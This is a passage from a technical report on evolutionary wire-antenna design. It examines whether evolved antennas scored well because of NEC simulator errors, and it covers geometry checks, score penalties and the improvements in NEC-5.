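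Linden reports neither of two further simulations that might have settled the matter. One is a repeat with thinner wire, which would model a slightly different antenna but remove most of the overlap. The other is a convergence test, which would use more segments. With nine segments on wire 4 instead of eight, the nearest match point would be 0.90 mm from the axis of wire 5, inside the metal. With twelve, it would be 0.68 mm away. If the results changed, it would be unclear whether the original model had been too coarse or the finer one had broken the rule.

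The physical antenna doesn't show whether the design stayed within the rule either, because the builder's tolerance was wider than the margin by which the design passed. If the far end of wire 5 were 3 mm out of place, the angle could be anywhere from about 7 to 12 degrees, so an accurate model of that antenna could meet the rule or break it. The measured pattern still broadly matched NEC's prediction, and the ground plane accounted for most of the difference. The sharp corner was most likely a minor flaw in the model and not the reason for the design's score. In general, the score of a design that is at or beyond the limit of a validity rule is uncertain, but it may still be close to correct.

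That conclusion applies to one antenna from the early runs. The designs that later scored 223 and 185 went through harder selection, which gave simulator errors more opportunity to contribute to their scores. Linden reports no measurements of those designs.

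## Which evolved antennas are known to have scored through a faulty model?

Nobody has shown, for any of the evolved antennas discussed below, that a particular fault in the model produced its score. However, some of the scores are almost certainly false, and several designers describe results that they recognised as impossible.

### What would prove a case

Proof would need three findings:

- *Breach*: the winning model breaks a validity rule, for example because a match point lies inside another wire.
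- *Dependence*: the score gets much worse when somebody removes the breach and changes as little else as possible.
- *Contradiction*: a measurement, or a simulator without the same weakness, gives a clearly worse result.

Any of these can have an explanation other than a faulty model. Linden's seven-wire antenna is right at the limit for match points, yet its measured pattern broadly agreed with NEC's. Moving a wire to remove a breach also changes the real antenna, so its true performance may have dropped along with the score. A built antenna can also perform worse than its simulation because the wire has resistance or was bent a few degrees off.

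NEC-4 corrects NEC-2's errors at steps in radius, but it also uses thin wires and match points, so both programs may be wrong even if they give the same result for two wires that almost touch. A program that divides the surface of each wire into patches would be a better check on NEC-2's results.

### A Yagi with a gain of 53 dB

Pitzer obtained the most extreme score with NEC-4, starting from a 14-rod Yagi that Lohn, Linden and others had evolved for NASA in 2001. The search could move and resize the rods and change their common thickness, and it optimized for high gain and low VSWR at 219, 235 and 251 MHz. The best antenna from four runs was only 1.68 metres long. At 251 MHz it had a reported gain of 53.00 dB, compared with 10.51 dB for the NASA antenna, and a VSWR of 1.20.

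A gain of 53 dB means the signal is 200,000 times stronger in the main direction than it would be if the antenna radiated equally in all directions. All the power would have to go into a beam about half a degree wide. An ordinary dish with that gain would be at least 200 metres across at this frequency. The Chu-Harrington benchmark for an antenna of this length, with rods as long as the search allowed (one metre), is about 16 dBi.

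The figure is almost certainly false. Superdirective antennas can exceed the benchmark, but they are so sensitive to resistance and small construction errors that an excess of 37 dB is implausible. If the beam is instead as wide as expected for a Yagi of this length, it would have to carry more than 10,000 times the power fed into the antenna.

The cause is much less clear. The rods are straight and parallel, so there are no bends or crossings. They had to be at least 0.05 wavelengths apart, or about 6 cm, which is 20 times the thickness of the winning antenna's wire. The search could make rods of any length up to a metre, which might have broken the simulator's limits on segment length. A sample Yagi file in the thesis divides each rod into seven segments. If the search did the same, any rod shorter than 84 mm would have segments less than eight radii long, and a one-metre rod would have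 segments of 0.12 wavelengths. But very short rods carry little current and slightly long segments normally cause modest errors, so neither seems enough to explain the result.

The fault may lie outside NEC. iSIGHT, a commercial program, ran the search and read values from places the user had marked in advance in NEC's output file. The thesis gives the main direction as θ = 90° in one place and θ = 0° in others, which are at right angles in NEC's coordinates. Pitzer also writes that complex numbers would have helped in calculating VSWR, but that iSIGHT could not handle them without an extra toolbox.

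One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the program calculated VSWR from the magnitude of the impedance alone. An impedance of 0.01 + j60 ohms would then get a VSWR of 1.20, although the correct value is above 10,000. A resistance wrongly close to zero also inflates the gain, so one error in the impedance could account for both reported figures.

An average gain test would have helped locate the fault. If the gain in NEC's table averaged far above 1 over the whole sphere, the simulation was wrong, and if it averaged 1, the 53 dB probably came from a mistake in reading the file. Pitzer neither ran this test nor took a measurement, and presented the improvement over the NASA antenna as validation of the method.

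Linden's Yagi, evolved with almost the same genes, performed nearly as well when measured as NEC-2 had predicted. Even with such a simple encoding, someone has to check whether the winning design's score is physically possible.

### Impossible results that designers noticed

Linden gives the clearest first-hand account of antennas suspected of scoring well because of simulator errors. These are two early tree-shaped designs with gains of up to 20.7 dBi. Their branches could run through each other, so it is plausible that they broke the simulator's modelling rules, but the case against them rests on his judgement, not on a measurement.

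*Generalized Antenna Algorithm* (jtklenke, 2020), a hobbyist's project log, describes another kind of impossible result, a negative VSWR. The goal was a low VSWR from 108 to 400 MHz. The genes are points in a 25 by 60 cm rectangle, and wires connect them into an outline. The simulator, a version of NEC that other programs can call, failed when wires crossed or came too close together, and it returned a negative VSWR for some other shapes.

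VSWR can't be below 1 in a real antenna. The program calculates it from the reflection coefficient Γ, the fraction of the incoming voltage wave that comes back from the antenna:

Γ = (Z − 50) / (Z + 50),  VSWR = (1 + |Γ|) / (1 − |Γ|)

Z is the antenna's impedance in ohms. If the simulator returns −10 ohms, |Γ| is 1.5 and the VSWR is −5. A negative resistance would mean that a passive wire supplies power to the transmitter.

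A search that minimises VSWR would rank a value of −5 above a perfect match. It would rank a resistance just below zero even higher, since −0.1 ohms gives a VSWR of −500. At +0.1 ohms the VSWR would be +500, one of the worst scores possible. A tiny error in the resistance could therefore give a nearly useless antenna the best score.

jtklenke noticed the problem and gave such shapes a high VSWR, so they could not win. This is good evidence that an evolutionary search can come across simulator errors that its score would reward. The log does not identify which feature of the shapes caused them. Nor would a check for negative resistance catch an error that turned 5 ohms into 50.

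Chuprin, Batchelor and Parker (2001), in *Design of Convoluted Wire Antennas Using A Genetic Algorithm*, also mention impossible results. They used a genetic algorithm to select wires from a flat square grid of 220 short ones, and calculated the performance with NEC-2. They write that a score based on impedance alone could favour antennas that radiate poorly in the desired plane or have "unphysical superdirective gains", so they added a term for the radiation pattern. They don't describe a specific antenna with such a gain, so it is unclear whether they had seen one or were guarding against the possibility.

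Their smallest published design does not look like an exploit. It is 7.5 cm on a side and works at 600 MHz, where the wavelength is 50 cm. Each grid wire is 7.5 mm long and 1 mm in radius. With one segment per wire, Δ/a is 7.5, just below the 8 needed to keep the field error under 1%. The grid also allows closed square loops with a perimeter of 0.06 wavelengths, a size at which Cebik advises against using NEC-2.

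The computed performance is nevertheless believable. The gain is about 1.7 dBi, as for any very short dipole. For the amount of reflection Chuprin and colleagues allowed, the 5% bandwidth corresponds to a Q of about 13, which is above the theoretical minimum of about 5 for a lossless antenna of this size. They left measurements to future work.

Casula and Mazzarella's Antenna 2A is a similar case to Pitzer's Yagi. No measurement or second simulator has shown whether its extreme directivity is real superdirectivity or an error.

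### Small antennas that somebody built

Searches for very small antennas should be especially prone to simulator error, because these antennas pack a lot of wire into little space. In *Electrically small self-resonant wire antennas optimized using a genetic algorithm*, Altshuler (2002) used NEC to look for bent wires that fit inside a small cube and resonate. A resonant antenna has zero reactance, whereas most small antennas have a large reactance and need a separate matching circuit to cancel it.

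The computed Q rose from 15.8 to 590 as the side of the cube shrank from 0.096 to 0.026 wavelengths. The measured Q rose from 16.0 to 134 as the side shrank from 0.093 to 0.037 wavelengths. The values of 590 and 134 come from antennas of different sizes, so the fourfold difference between them is not a measure of NEC's error.

For a fairer comparison, the table includes estimates of the Q that NEC would give at the two measured sizes, interpolated with a power law through the two computed end points. In this law, Q is proportional to the side of the cube to the power −2.8, close to the −3 expected for very small antennas. The last column gives the theoretical minimum Q for a lossless antenna in the same cube on a ground plane.

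| Side of cube (wavelengths) | Q from NEC | Measured Q | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 15.8 | | 3.8 |
| 0.093 | about 17 (estimated) | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.037 | about 220 (estimated) | 134 | 47 |
| 0.026 | 590 | | 130 |

The measured value is within about 10% of the estimate for the larger cube and about 40% below it for the smaller one. Individual antennas can lie well off a line drawn through two points, so this gap may not be real.

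If it is real, resistance in the wire could explain it. Resistance dissipates energy and lowers Q in proportion to the efficiency, so an efficiency of about 60% would reduce a lossless Q of 220 to about 134. An antenna 0.037 wavelengths high on a ground plane has a radiation resistance of at most about 2.2 ohms, so a loss resistance of 1.4 ohms or less in the wire and its connections would be enough. This works only if the computed values left out some of those losses.

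Inaccurate construction is a less likely cause. With a Q of 134 the bandwidth is under 1%, so a small error in the wire's length would shift the antenna off its intended frequency, but it should not change Q by 40%.

NEC may also have modelled closely spaced wires incorrectly. *The Significance of Genetic Representation in Genetic Antenna Design*, by O'Donnell, Altshuler and Best, reports that Altshuler's antennas usually contained 0.25 to 0.35 wavelengths of wire, whatever the size of the cube. In a cube 0.037 wavelengths on a side, that is seven to nine times the side length. The encoding kept each straight piece longer than NEC's minimum segment length, but that does not prevent sharp bends or close wires.

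Whatever the cause, the gap doesn't look like an exploit. Designers usually want a low Q because it gives more bandwidth, and NEC's Q was higher than the measured one. But the measurements stop at 0.037 wavelengths, so the most tightly folded antennas, where NEC is least reliable, have only computed values.

O'Donnell and colleagues then tried an encoding that builds the wire from many short pieces of equal length, with each gene setting the turn from one piece to the next. In a cube of 0.05 wavelengths, the best antenna from this encoding had a VSWR about a third lower than the best from Altshuler's. O'Donnell and colleagues computed these results with NEC-4 and state that measurements had not confirmed them.

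This improvement could easily be real. For a resonant antenna with a resistance below 50 ohms, VSWR is 50 divided by the resistance, so cutting it by a third means raising the resistance by half. The radiation resistance of an antenna this short can be anywhere from about 1 to 4 ohms, depending on how evenly the current is spread over its height. But an error of about an ohm in the simulated resistance could produce the same improvement, and NEC errors are more likely with an encoding that has more bends.

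Choo and colleagues built several of their evolved small antennas and compared the measurements with NEC simulations. In their abstract, they report no contradiction between the two but give no figures for the level of agreement.

The best-known objection to such antennas is that designers have let optimisers produce them with little regard for physics. It comes from a textbook passage quoted by the forum user meindnoch. The passage warns that cramming a long wire into a small volume increases losses and usually leaves a narrow bandwidth, and it names designs by Altshuler and by Choo and colleagues. These drawbacks are not simulator errors, because an accurate simulation that included the wire's resistance would also show them.

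### Scores that only look suspicious

Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna*, report a score slightly above a theoretical maximum. They evolved a straight antenna 8.7 wavelengths long, with inductors and capacitors inserted along the wire. The aim was to beat a commercial 12 dBi antenna. NEC-4 gave the winner a gain of 12.43 dBi. They had estimated the practical maximum by assuming the same current along the whole antenna:

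10 log₁₀(2L) = 12.41 dBi

where L is the length in wavelengths. This formula is an approximation for long antennas. The exact directivity for a uniform current is

D = 2 / ∫ [sin(πLu) / (πLu)]² (1 − u²) du

with u running from −1 to 1. For L = 8.7, D is 17.8, or 12.51 dBi. The winner is therefore 0.08 dB below the value for a uniform current.

The geometry is no cause for concern either, because the antenna is a single straight line without bends, crossings or neighbouring wires, and every segment is at least 20 radii long. The search went through roughly seven million candidates and selected only for gain, so it would probably have found any large errors NEC-4 made in favour of such antennas.

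A real version would still perform worse than its score indicates, because the model left out losses. The sample input file gives its inductor no resistance. It also specifies a wire radius of 0.0005 wavelengths, which is only 0.06 mm at the commercial antenna's frequency of 2450 MHz. The score also did not cover the rest of the band, where the gain fell to 10.34 dBi at 2500 MHz.

In *Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a Military Ionosonde Antenna*, O'Donnell, Barton and colleagues added six pairs of wires to an Air Force antenna that sends radio signals up to the ionosphere, and their search kept shrinking the highest pair almost to nothing. NEC's minimum segment length is 0.001 wavelengths, or 15 cm at 2 MHz, so the shrunken wires could in principle have fallen below it.

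The simpler explanation is that the wire did not help where they first connected it, at the edge of the existing antenna's wires. Performance improved considerably when they attached it to one of the new ground stakes instead. They report only simulated scores for the final antenna.

One example from an amateur-radio program shows a modelling limit that no search had a chance to exploit. Schlatterbeck's *Optimize antennas using NEC and a genetic algorithm* includes a model of the HB9CV, a popular beam antenna with two rods. Short wires called phasing stubs run close to the rods and feed them with the right timing. Schlatterbeck calls the model very crude because NEC-2 does not handle parallel wires well when they are too close. The model served mainly as a comparison for the antennas that the program evolved.

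The other example is a nine-element log-periodic antenna, which has a row of rods of graduated length. The real antenna performs better than NEC calculates, so Schlatterbeck did not set up a search for it.

### How the candidates compare

The table lists the evolved designs with the most suspicious scores or geometry, along with Altshuler's antennas, which have been measured. "Not tested" means no test is on record.

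| Antenna | Breach | Dependence | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitzer's 53 dB Yagi | None shown | Not tested | Far above the benchmark for its size; no measurement |
| Casula and Mazzarella's Antenna 2A | None shown | Not tested | Far above the benchmark for its size; no measurement |
| Linden's tree antennas | Plausible (crossed wires) | Not tested | Linden's judgement only |
| jtklenke's shapes with negative VSWR | Not identified | Not tested | Physically impossible, but excluded from winning |
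| Chuprin and colleagues' smallest antenna | Slight (Δ/a of 7.5) | Not tested | None |
| Linden's seven-wire antenna | At the limit | Not tested | None; measured pattern broadly agreed |
| Altshuler's small antennas | None shown | Not tested | None; measured Q no worse than NEC's |

The dependence column is empty because few designers have a reason to run that test. A designer who suspects a false winner can discard it, correct the program and start again. If the program rejects bad shapes during the search, there is even less evidence, because those shapes never become winners.

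Koza and colleagues mention no false scores when they describe Jones's 1999 thesis, a 2000 paper by Comisky, Yu and Koza, and the antenna that Lohn, Hornby and Linden evolved for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, but they give each project only a sentence or two. The abstract of *A Comparison of Genetic Programming with Genetic Algorithms for Wire Antenna Design* (Williams and Molteno, 2008) mentions none either. Abstracts normally describe final results, so this one would be unlikely to include a false winner that the designers caught along the way.

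## Which constraints did designers add, and how well do they work?

Designers have four ways to keep a search away from geometries that NEC models badly. They can choose genes that cannot encode these geometries, check each design before simulating it, use a simulator that stops with an error on them, or penalize such geometries in the score.

### Limits in the genes

The most reliable constraints are limits built into the genes, because the search never produces a design that breaks them. *Evolutionary Optimization of Yagi-Uda Antennas*, by Lohn, Kraus and colleagues, describes the search behind the 14-rod NASA Yagi that Pitzer later used as a starting point. Each rod had one gene for its length and one for its spacing, which had to be between 0.05 and 0.75 wavelengths. All the rods in an antenna had the same radius, between 2 and 6 mm. Even the thickest rods at the smallest spacing were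 therefore five diameters apart, and Burke found errors for close parallel wires only when they were less than about two diameters apart.

The program used segments 0.1 wavelengths long, the longest that NEC's general rule allows. Lohn and colleagues give the wavelength at 235 MHz, the centre of the band, as 1.195 metres, but that is the wavelength at 251 MHz, the top of the band. The error was lucky, because segments based on the correct wavelength for 235 MHz, 1.276 metres, would have been slightly too long at 251 MHz.

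The program removed only rods of exactly zero length, so very short ones could remain. A rod's length could take about 17 million values between zero and 1.5 wavelengths. If the lengths in the first population of 6,000 antennas were uniformly random, there was only about one chance in 200 that any of the 84,000 rods had a length of exactly zero, but about 56 would have been shorter than NEC's minimum segment length of 0.001 wavelengths. Such short rods carry almost no current, so they probably did little harm.

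Koza and colleagues limited each wire in their straight antenna to between 0.025 and 1 wavelength, with segments of 0.05 wavelengths. The program then scaled the whole antenna to a fixed length of 8.7 wavelengths, which stretched the wires in their printed example about eightfold. An antenna with many wires would shrink instead, and its shortest wires could end up below the minimum. A limit on a gene therefore holds in the finished antenna only if no later step changes the same dimension.

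Limits on simple dimensions can also prevent sharp corners. Mladenov's *nec.opt tutorial* optimises a zigzag television antenna whose general shape the user fixes in advance. Its limits make each sloping piece at least 7 cm high and at most 30 cm wide, or 33 cm for the middle one. The file sets no limit on angles, but by trigonometry these dimensions prevent any bend sharper than about 25 degrees.

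The program also chooses the number of segments, at ten per half wavelength at 800 MHz, but this automatic rule doesn't guarantee an acceptable Δ/a. The segments are about 19 mm long and the wire's radius is 3.2 mm, so Δ/a is only 5.9, below the 8 needed to keep the field error under 1%.

In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) evolved one arm of a satellite antenna and copied it three times around a vertical axis. In the version with branches, the arm had to stay within its own quarter of the space, so different arms could not cross. With four wires per arm, the antenna would have 120 pairs of wires, but only the six pairs within one arm would need checking for crossings.

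Limits in the genes can also exclude good shapes that nobody had thought of, so Casula and Mazzarella assumed no starting structure and filtered the designs afterwards.

### Checks before and during the simulation

Casula and Mazzarella's software builds each antenna completely, then discards it if two elements intersect or come too close. Their encoding helps prevent this by placing the centres of all the elements on one line. But an antenna can pass this check and still break the rule that the ratio of segment length to wire radius (Δ/a) should be above 8. The three wires in their sample NEC file have a Δ/a of 5.6 to 5.8. Using about a third fewer segments would bring it above 8.

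Trueman and Kubina's program CHECK turned NEC's modelling rules into automatic tests and sorted violations into warnings and errors. AN-SOF, a commercial antenna simulator, has a similar system. AN-SOF's *how to detect errors in a model* describes one command that checks the segments of each wire, highlighting errors in red and warnings in yellow, and another that looks for overlapping wires. Separating errors from warnings is useful in a search because a program can reject designs with errors outright and leave those with warnings for a person to review at the end.

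NEC2++, Tim Molteno's rewrite of NEC-2 in C++, builds the checks into the simulator. According to its own description, it throws an exception if wires intersect or lie too close together. An exception is an error signal that stops the calculation and normally ends the program unless other code handles it. NEC2++ also throws an exception if the midpoint of a wire's first or last segment, which is the match point nearest that end, lies inside another wire. Linden's seven-wire antenna would just pass this test, but it would fail if the longer wire at its sharpest corner were divided into one more segment.

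In an unattended search, an exception is much safer than a printed message. For example, if two lines in the input file each put an electrical component on the same segment, NEC-2 adds the components' impedances, prints a note that *Error Messages* describes as purely informative, and continues. A program that extracts only the gain and impedance from the output would skip the note.

The midpoint test can also reject a practical antenna because of how the user divided it into segments. *necpp collinear antenna error* (kzyapkov, 2018) contains a model of an antenna that receives aircraft position signals at 1090 MHz. Each of its two long arms is 153 mm of wire cut into 150 segments. The arms meet other wires at right angles, so the nearest match point is 0.51 mm from the axis of a wire 0.75 mm in radius, which puts it inside that wire. Ecosyste.ms' *tmolteno/necpp issues and pull requests*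 lists a complaint by kzyapkov, titled with the midpoint error, that is probably about this model.

The program correctly flagged a problem, but the cause was too many segments, not the antenna's shape. With 101 or fewer segments on each arm, those match points would be outside the other wires. With 25, Δ/a would also be above 8.

NEC2++ had fewer safeguards against thick segments. In *NEC2++*, Molteno (2014) mentions work on a warning for Δ/a below 4 when the user has not chosen the extended kernel. An earlier guide to the program, Debian's *users_guide.tex*, recommends the ordinary kernel only when Δ/a is above 10. The guide's example of a vertical antenna uses the ordinary kernel with a Δ/a of 5.6, so a filter based on that limit would reject it.

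### A checking algorithm

A filter with four tests can cover the main geometry rules. The table applies them to Linden's seven-wire antenna and to a pair of crossing wires from the NEC2++ test files. λ is the wavelength, which for the crossing wires is NEC2++'s default of one metre.

| Test | Limit | Crossing wires | Linden's seven-wire antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment length Δ | 0.001λ to 0.1λ | 0.14λ and 0.20λ: fail | 0.058λ to 0.067λ: pass |
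| Δ/a | At least 8 | 29 and 40: pass | 10.8 to 12.5: pass |
| Distance between wires without a common corner | More than m times the sum of their radii | 0 mm: fail | 10 mm: pass |
| Distance from match point to the other wire at a corner | More than the other wire's radius | No common corner | 1.01 mm, limit 1 mm: pass |

The factor m sets the clearance. With m = 1, the test excludes only wires whose surfaces touch or overlap. Cebik's advice to leave several diameters between wires corresponds to an m of 3 or more. If the antenna must work over a band, the program should apply the upper limit on segment length at the highest frequency and the lower limit at the lowest frequency.

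The third test needs the shortest distance between two straight wires. Let one wire start at P and run along the vector u, so that its points are P + su, with s from 0 to 1. The points of the other are Q + tv, with t from 0 to 1. With w = P − Q, the closest points on the two lines are at

s = [(u·v)(v·w) − (v·v)(u·w)] / D

t = [(u·u)(v·w) − (u·v)(u·w)] / D

D = (u·u)(v·v) − (u·v)²

If s and t are both between 0 and 1, the distance is the length of w + su − tv. Otherwise, or if the wires are parallel and D is zero, the closest approach involves an end of one of the wires. The program then computes the distance from each of the four ends to the other wire and takes the smallest. The point on the second wire nearest to an end E is at

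t = (E − Q)·v / (v·v)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any above 1 by 1. The fourth test can use the same formula, with a match point in place of E.

NEC's rules apply to segments, but the segments of a straight wire all lie on one line, so checking pairs of whole wires finds the same minimum distance with far fewer checks. Linden's antenna has 741 pairs of segments but only 21 pairs of wires, six of which share a corner.

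The crossing wires come from Debian's *intersection.nec*, which carries a comment that the model should fail. One wire runs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) and the other from (0.3, 0, 0) to (0.3, 1, 0), in metres. Both are 5 mm in radius. This gives

u = (1, 1, 0), v = (0, 1, 0), w = (−0.3, 0, 0)

u·u = 2, u·v = 1, v·v = 1, u·w = −0.3, v·w = 0

D = 2 × 1 − 1² = 1

s = [1 × 0 − 1 × (−0.3)] / 1 = 0.3

t = [2 × 0 − 1 × (−0.3)] / 1 = 0.3

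Both closest points are (0.3, 0.3, 0), so the distance is zero and the wires fail the check. The crossing falls a tenth of the way along the third of each wire's seven segments, so NEC-2 would simulate the wires as unconnected. If one wire were 8 mm higher, s and t would not change, but the distance would be 8 mm and the wires' surfaces would still overlap by 2 mm. If it were 20 mm higher, the wires would pass with m = 1 and fail with m = 3.

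Checking one pair takes fewer than 100 multiplications, so checking Linden's antenna takes about 2,000. Factoring its 39-segment matrix takes about 20,000 multiplications of complex numbers, and NEC has to fill the matrix first. The check takes a smaller share of the computation on larger antennas, because doubling the size roughly quadruples the number of pairs but multiplies the factoring work by eight.

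### Limits in the score

Koza and colleagues give a "debilitating value of fitness" to any antenna that NEC cannot simulate, and to any that begins or ends with an electrical component instead of a wire. These antennas then have almost no chance of becoming parents.

Other programs correct the gain with the average gain test, which compares the power a model radiates with the power fed into it. At 470 MHz, Mladenov's program reports a correction of 0.146 dB and a gain of 9.674 dBi. The gain appears to include the correction already, because adding the correction back gives exactly 9.82, and NEC prints gains to two decimal places. An antenna optimiser from the Public Software Group also has a script that compensates for NEC-2's errors by normalising the gain to that of a lossless antenna.

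In Cebik's test of a dipole with an unconnected wire beside it, this correction cancels the false gain at the closest spacing, so that gain would no longer steer a search there. But the correction does not work for every antenna. It made Cebik's tapered Yagi look about 0.6 dB worse than it should.

The test also takes time, because NEC has to compute the gain in about 16,000 directions at intervals of two degrees, while Koza and colleagues' score used the gain in only one. If the model includes resistance, the program also needs a second simulation without it. Mladenov's output repeats each correction for nine or ten neighbouring frequencies, which suggests that the program ran the test only four times for 39 frequencies.

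Mladenov also suggests adjusting the radius of the short wire at the feed until the average gain is 1. A model tuned this way can pass the average-gain test without being accurate, so passing is no longer independent evidence of accuracy. The adjustment also creates a step in wire thickness at the feed, and NEC-2 models such steps badly.

Ecosyste.ms lists a report by Schlatterbeck that NEC2++ computed the average gain incorrectly, along with a proposed fix. A program that used the faulty average to correct its scores would have added an error to every score.

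For the Space Technology 5 antenna with branches, Lohn and colleagues simulated each design several times, with small random changes to the angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. They did this to allow for imprecise manufacturing, but the method also penalises a design whose score depends on one exact geometry, whether the cause is real sensitivity or a simulator error. It helps little against errors that change gradually with geometry, such as those in close parallel wires, because every varied copy has nearly the same error. They also set the target gain 0.5 dB above the required minimum, partly to leave room for simulation errors.

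### Rejection, penalties and repair

Once a program has found an invalid design, it can reject it, penalise it or repair it.

*Rejection* is the simplest method. It works well if most designs are valid but can be very wasteful if they are not. Eight random wires in a flat square make 28 pairs, each with a 23% chance of crossing. If the crossings were independent, the chance of having none would be 0.77²⁸, or about one in 1,500. The geometry check is fast enough that the program could still fill a first population this way, but many of the children would also have crossings. Rejection also treats a design that barely misses a limit the same as one with ten crossings.

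A *graded penalty* tells the search which invalid designs are closer to being valid. For each limit that a design fails to reach, the program can add

V = 1 − (actual value / required value)

With m = 1, the crossing wires in the example have a V of 1. If they were 9 mm apart, V would be 0.1. It is difficult to decide how many penalty points to assign to each unit of V. In Linden's first Yagi score, one decibel of gain was worth one point, so a 10-point penalty would not have offset 20 dB of false gain.

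A safer method is to simulate only valid designs. The program ranks all the others below the worst valid design and orders them by V, so the search can still move towards valid shapes. NEC never computes the gain of invalid designs, so a false gain cannot help them. As with rejection, a good design may be hard to reach if every series of small steps towards it passes through invalid ones. For example, the search may have to pass through a crossing to move a wire from one side of another wire to the opposite side.

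*Repair* changes the design until it passes. The simplest repair changes only the number of segments and keeps the antenna's shape. This would have been enough for the long arms of kzyapkov's antenna. Crossing wires need a larger change. The program could split both wires at (0.3, 0.3, 0) and join the four pieces there. The model would then match bare wires that touch, but current could flow along new paths, so the antenna might perform quite differently from its parents.

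A repair can also break another rule. Joining the crossing wires creates two 45-degree corners, where the match-point test requires a Δ/a above 2.8. These wires easily satisfy that requirement, but thick wires that cross at a narrow angle might not. The program therefore must rerun all the tests after each repair. Some faults cannot be repaired without changing the antenna's shape. For example, the sharpest corner in Linden's seven-wire antenna cannot meet Cebik's stricter recommendation with any acceptable number of segments.

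### How the checks fail

A hard limit caps the false gain a design can have, but the search still favors false gain up to that limit. In Cebik's dipole test, a minimum spacing of 4 inches would exclude the largest error, but a search for gain alone would tend to settle at exactly 4 inches, where the false gain is still about 0.2 dB. Winning designs that cluster at a limit are therefore worth simulating again with a different program, although the best real antennas may also be there.

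A stricter limit leaves less error but excludes more good antennas. For wires like Linden's, with a Δ/a of about 12, the match-point rule excludes bends sharper than about 10 degrees. Cebik's recommendation to keep the middle third of each segment clear excludes bends sharper than about 28 degrees. If the wires pointed in random directions, the match-point rule would reject about 4% of seven-wire antennas and Cebik's would reject about 31%. Cebik's would also reject the antenna that Linden and Altshuler built, whose measured pattern broadly agreed with NEC's.

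The same conflict arises in NEC2++. When Molteno added the midpoint test, the program's own benchmark model failed it because some wires met at very acute angles, and the model had to be changed. According to Ecosyste.ms, Schlatterbeck later asked for an option to turn off the intersection check. He wrote the optimiser described in PyPI's *antenna optimizer*, which simulates its antennas with NEC2++. His request shows that even someone who runs automatic searches may need to simulate models that the check rejects.

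Geometry tests also catch only errors that people have already identified. The four tests above would miss small closed loops, misaligned segments on neighbouring wires and junctions between wires of unequal radius. Pitzer's Yagi, with its reported gain of 53 dB, had straight, parallel rods at an acceptable spacing, so the geometry rules might have missed it. A simple limit on believable gain would have caught it.

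A geometry test also cannot find mistakes in the score. Molteno's report includes a sample program for calculating VSWR with a 50-ohm cable. The printed program would not run because a variable is misspelt. With the spelling corrected, it would still contain a worse mistake, since it enters the cable's impedance as a reactance of 50 ohms instead of a resistance. An antenna that matched the cable perfectly would then appear to reflect all its power. A search using this program would select for an impedance of 0 + j50 ohms, but an antenna with no resistance radiates nothing.

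Failed simulations also need a score, and zero is an unsafe default. In Linden's formula for the crooked-wire antenna, zero is a perfect score. In Mladenov's program, a score of about zero means the antenna has reached its target gain. Zero is unsafe even when higher scores are better. The sample antenna that Koza and colleagues use to explain their method has a gain of −0.79 dBi, so a failed simulation scored as 0 dBi would rank above it.

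A crash can also leave the previous antenna's output file in place. If the search program doesn't check that the file is new, it gives the failed design that antenna's score. Calling the simulator as a library, as NEC2++ allows, avoids this problem because there is no output file to read. However, at the time of Molteno's 2014 report, C programs could not yet handle the library's exceptions, so a search written in C needed its own geometry check.

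Some valid results contain placeholders that can distort a score. NEC prints a gain of −999.99 dB in directions where the field is zero, such as straight above a vertical wire. Suppose a search minimises the average gain, in decibels, over 72 directions to reduce unwanted radiation. One exact zero would lower that average by about 14 dB, even if the other 71 directions did not improve. Raising every value below some floor, such as −40 dB, to that floor would prevent this.

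Measuring how much a check helps would require running the same search many times with and without it, then comparing the winners in a more accurate simulator or building them. The 13 NASA Yagi runs can't provide this comparison because they all used the same limits, but they do show how much results vary by chance. They differed only in their random numbers, yet the gains of their best antennas at the centre frequency ranged from 8.79 to 10.58 dB. With that much variation, detecting an average difference of 0.2 dB would take roughly 100 runs with the check and 100 without.

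## Do newer solvers and newer search methods remove the problem?

NEC-5, the latest version of NEC, is almost a complete rewrite, and it removes several errors that a search could exploit in earlier versions. NEC-4 had already corrected the error that occurs where a wire's radius changes abruptly, by moving the current filament from the wire's axis to its surface, but it still tested the field at only one match point per segment.

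### What NEC-5 computes differently

NEC-5 tests the field along a path from the middle of one segment to the middle of the next. It requires

∫ E · dl = jω ∫ A · dl + Φ₂ − Φ₁

where E is the field from the source, A is the vector potential, which depends on the currents, and Φ is the scalar potential, which depends on the charges. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two midpoints. NEC-5 computes both potentials only at the midpoints, and it estimates the integral of A from those two values.

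The path runs through the point where the two segments meet, so at a corner of a crooked wire NEC-5 tests a path that goes round the corner, while NEC-2 and NEC-4 test only points half a segment away on either side. In a closed loop of wire, the differences in Φ add up to exactly zero because each midpoint's potential is added once and subtracted once. This prevents the false voltage that NEC-4 can create in a small loop.

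NEC-5 also comes close to using the exact kernel. It splits the main factor into two parts:

exp(−jkR)/R = 1/R + [exp(−jkR) − 1]/R

The first part becomes infinite when the distance R is zero, and NEC-5 averages it properly around the wire's circumference. The second part stays finite, so NEC-5 can safely use the reduced kernel's simpler distance for it.

The table gives the results of Burke's tests of the two programs, with s/d again standing for the spacing of parallel wires in diameters.

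| Test | NEC-4 | NEC-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-wave dipole, radius 0.01λ | Fails below a Δ/a of about 0.16 | Smooth down to 0.01 |
| Square loop, sides 0.1λ, same radius | Fails below a Δ/a of about 1 | Converges smoothly |
| Feed segment shorter or longer than its neighbours | Wrong voltage and resistance | Little effect |
| Small loop near a driven dipole | False current grows as frequency falls | Correct down to a circumference of 0.00004λ |
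| Small vertical loop close to the ground | Negative resistance at small sizes | Positive resistance |
| Close parallel wires | Wrong below an s/d of about 2 | Wrong below about 2 with wires; correct down to 1.1 with surface patches |

NEC-4 computes negative resistances when the loop's circumference is below about 0.16 wavelengths and its lower edge is near the ground. These matter most for a search because they produce the same impossible VSWR values that jtklenke had to exclude.

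The feed result also removes a search's opportunity to shift the computed gain just by making the segments around the feed unequal, as it can in NEC-4.

### Which errors remain

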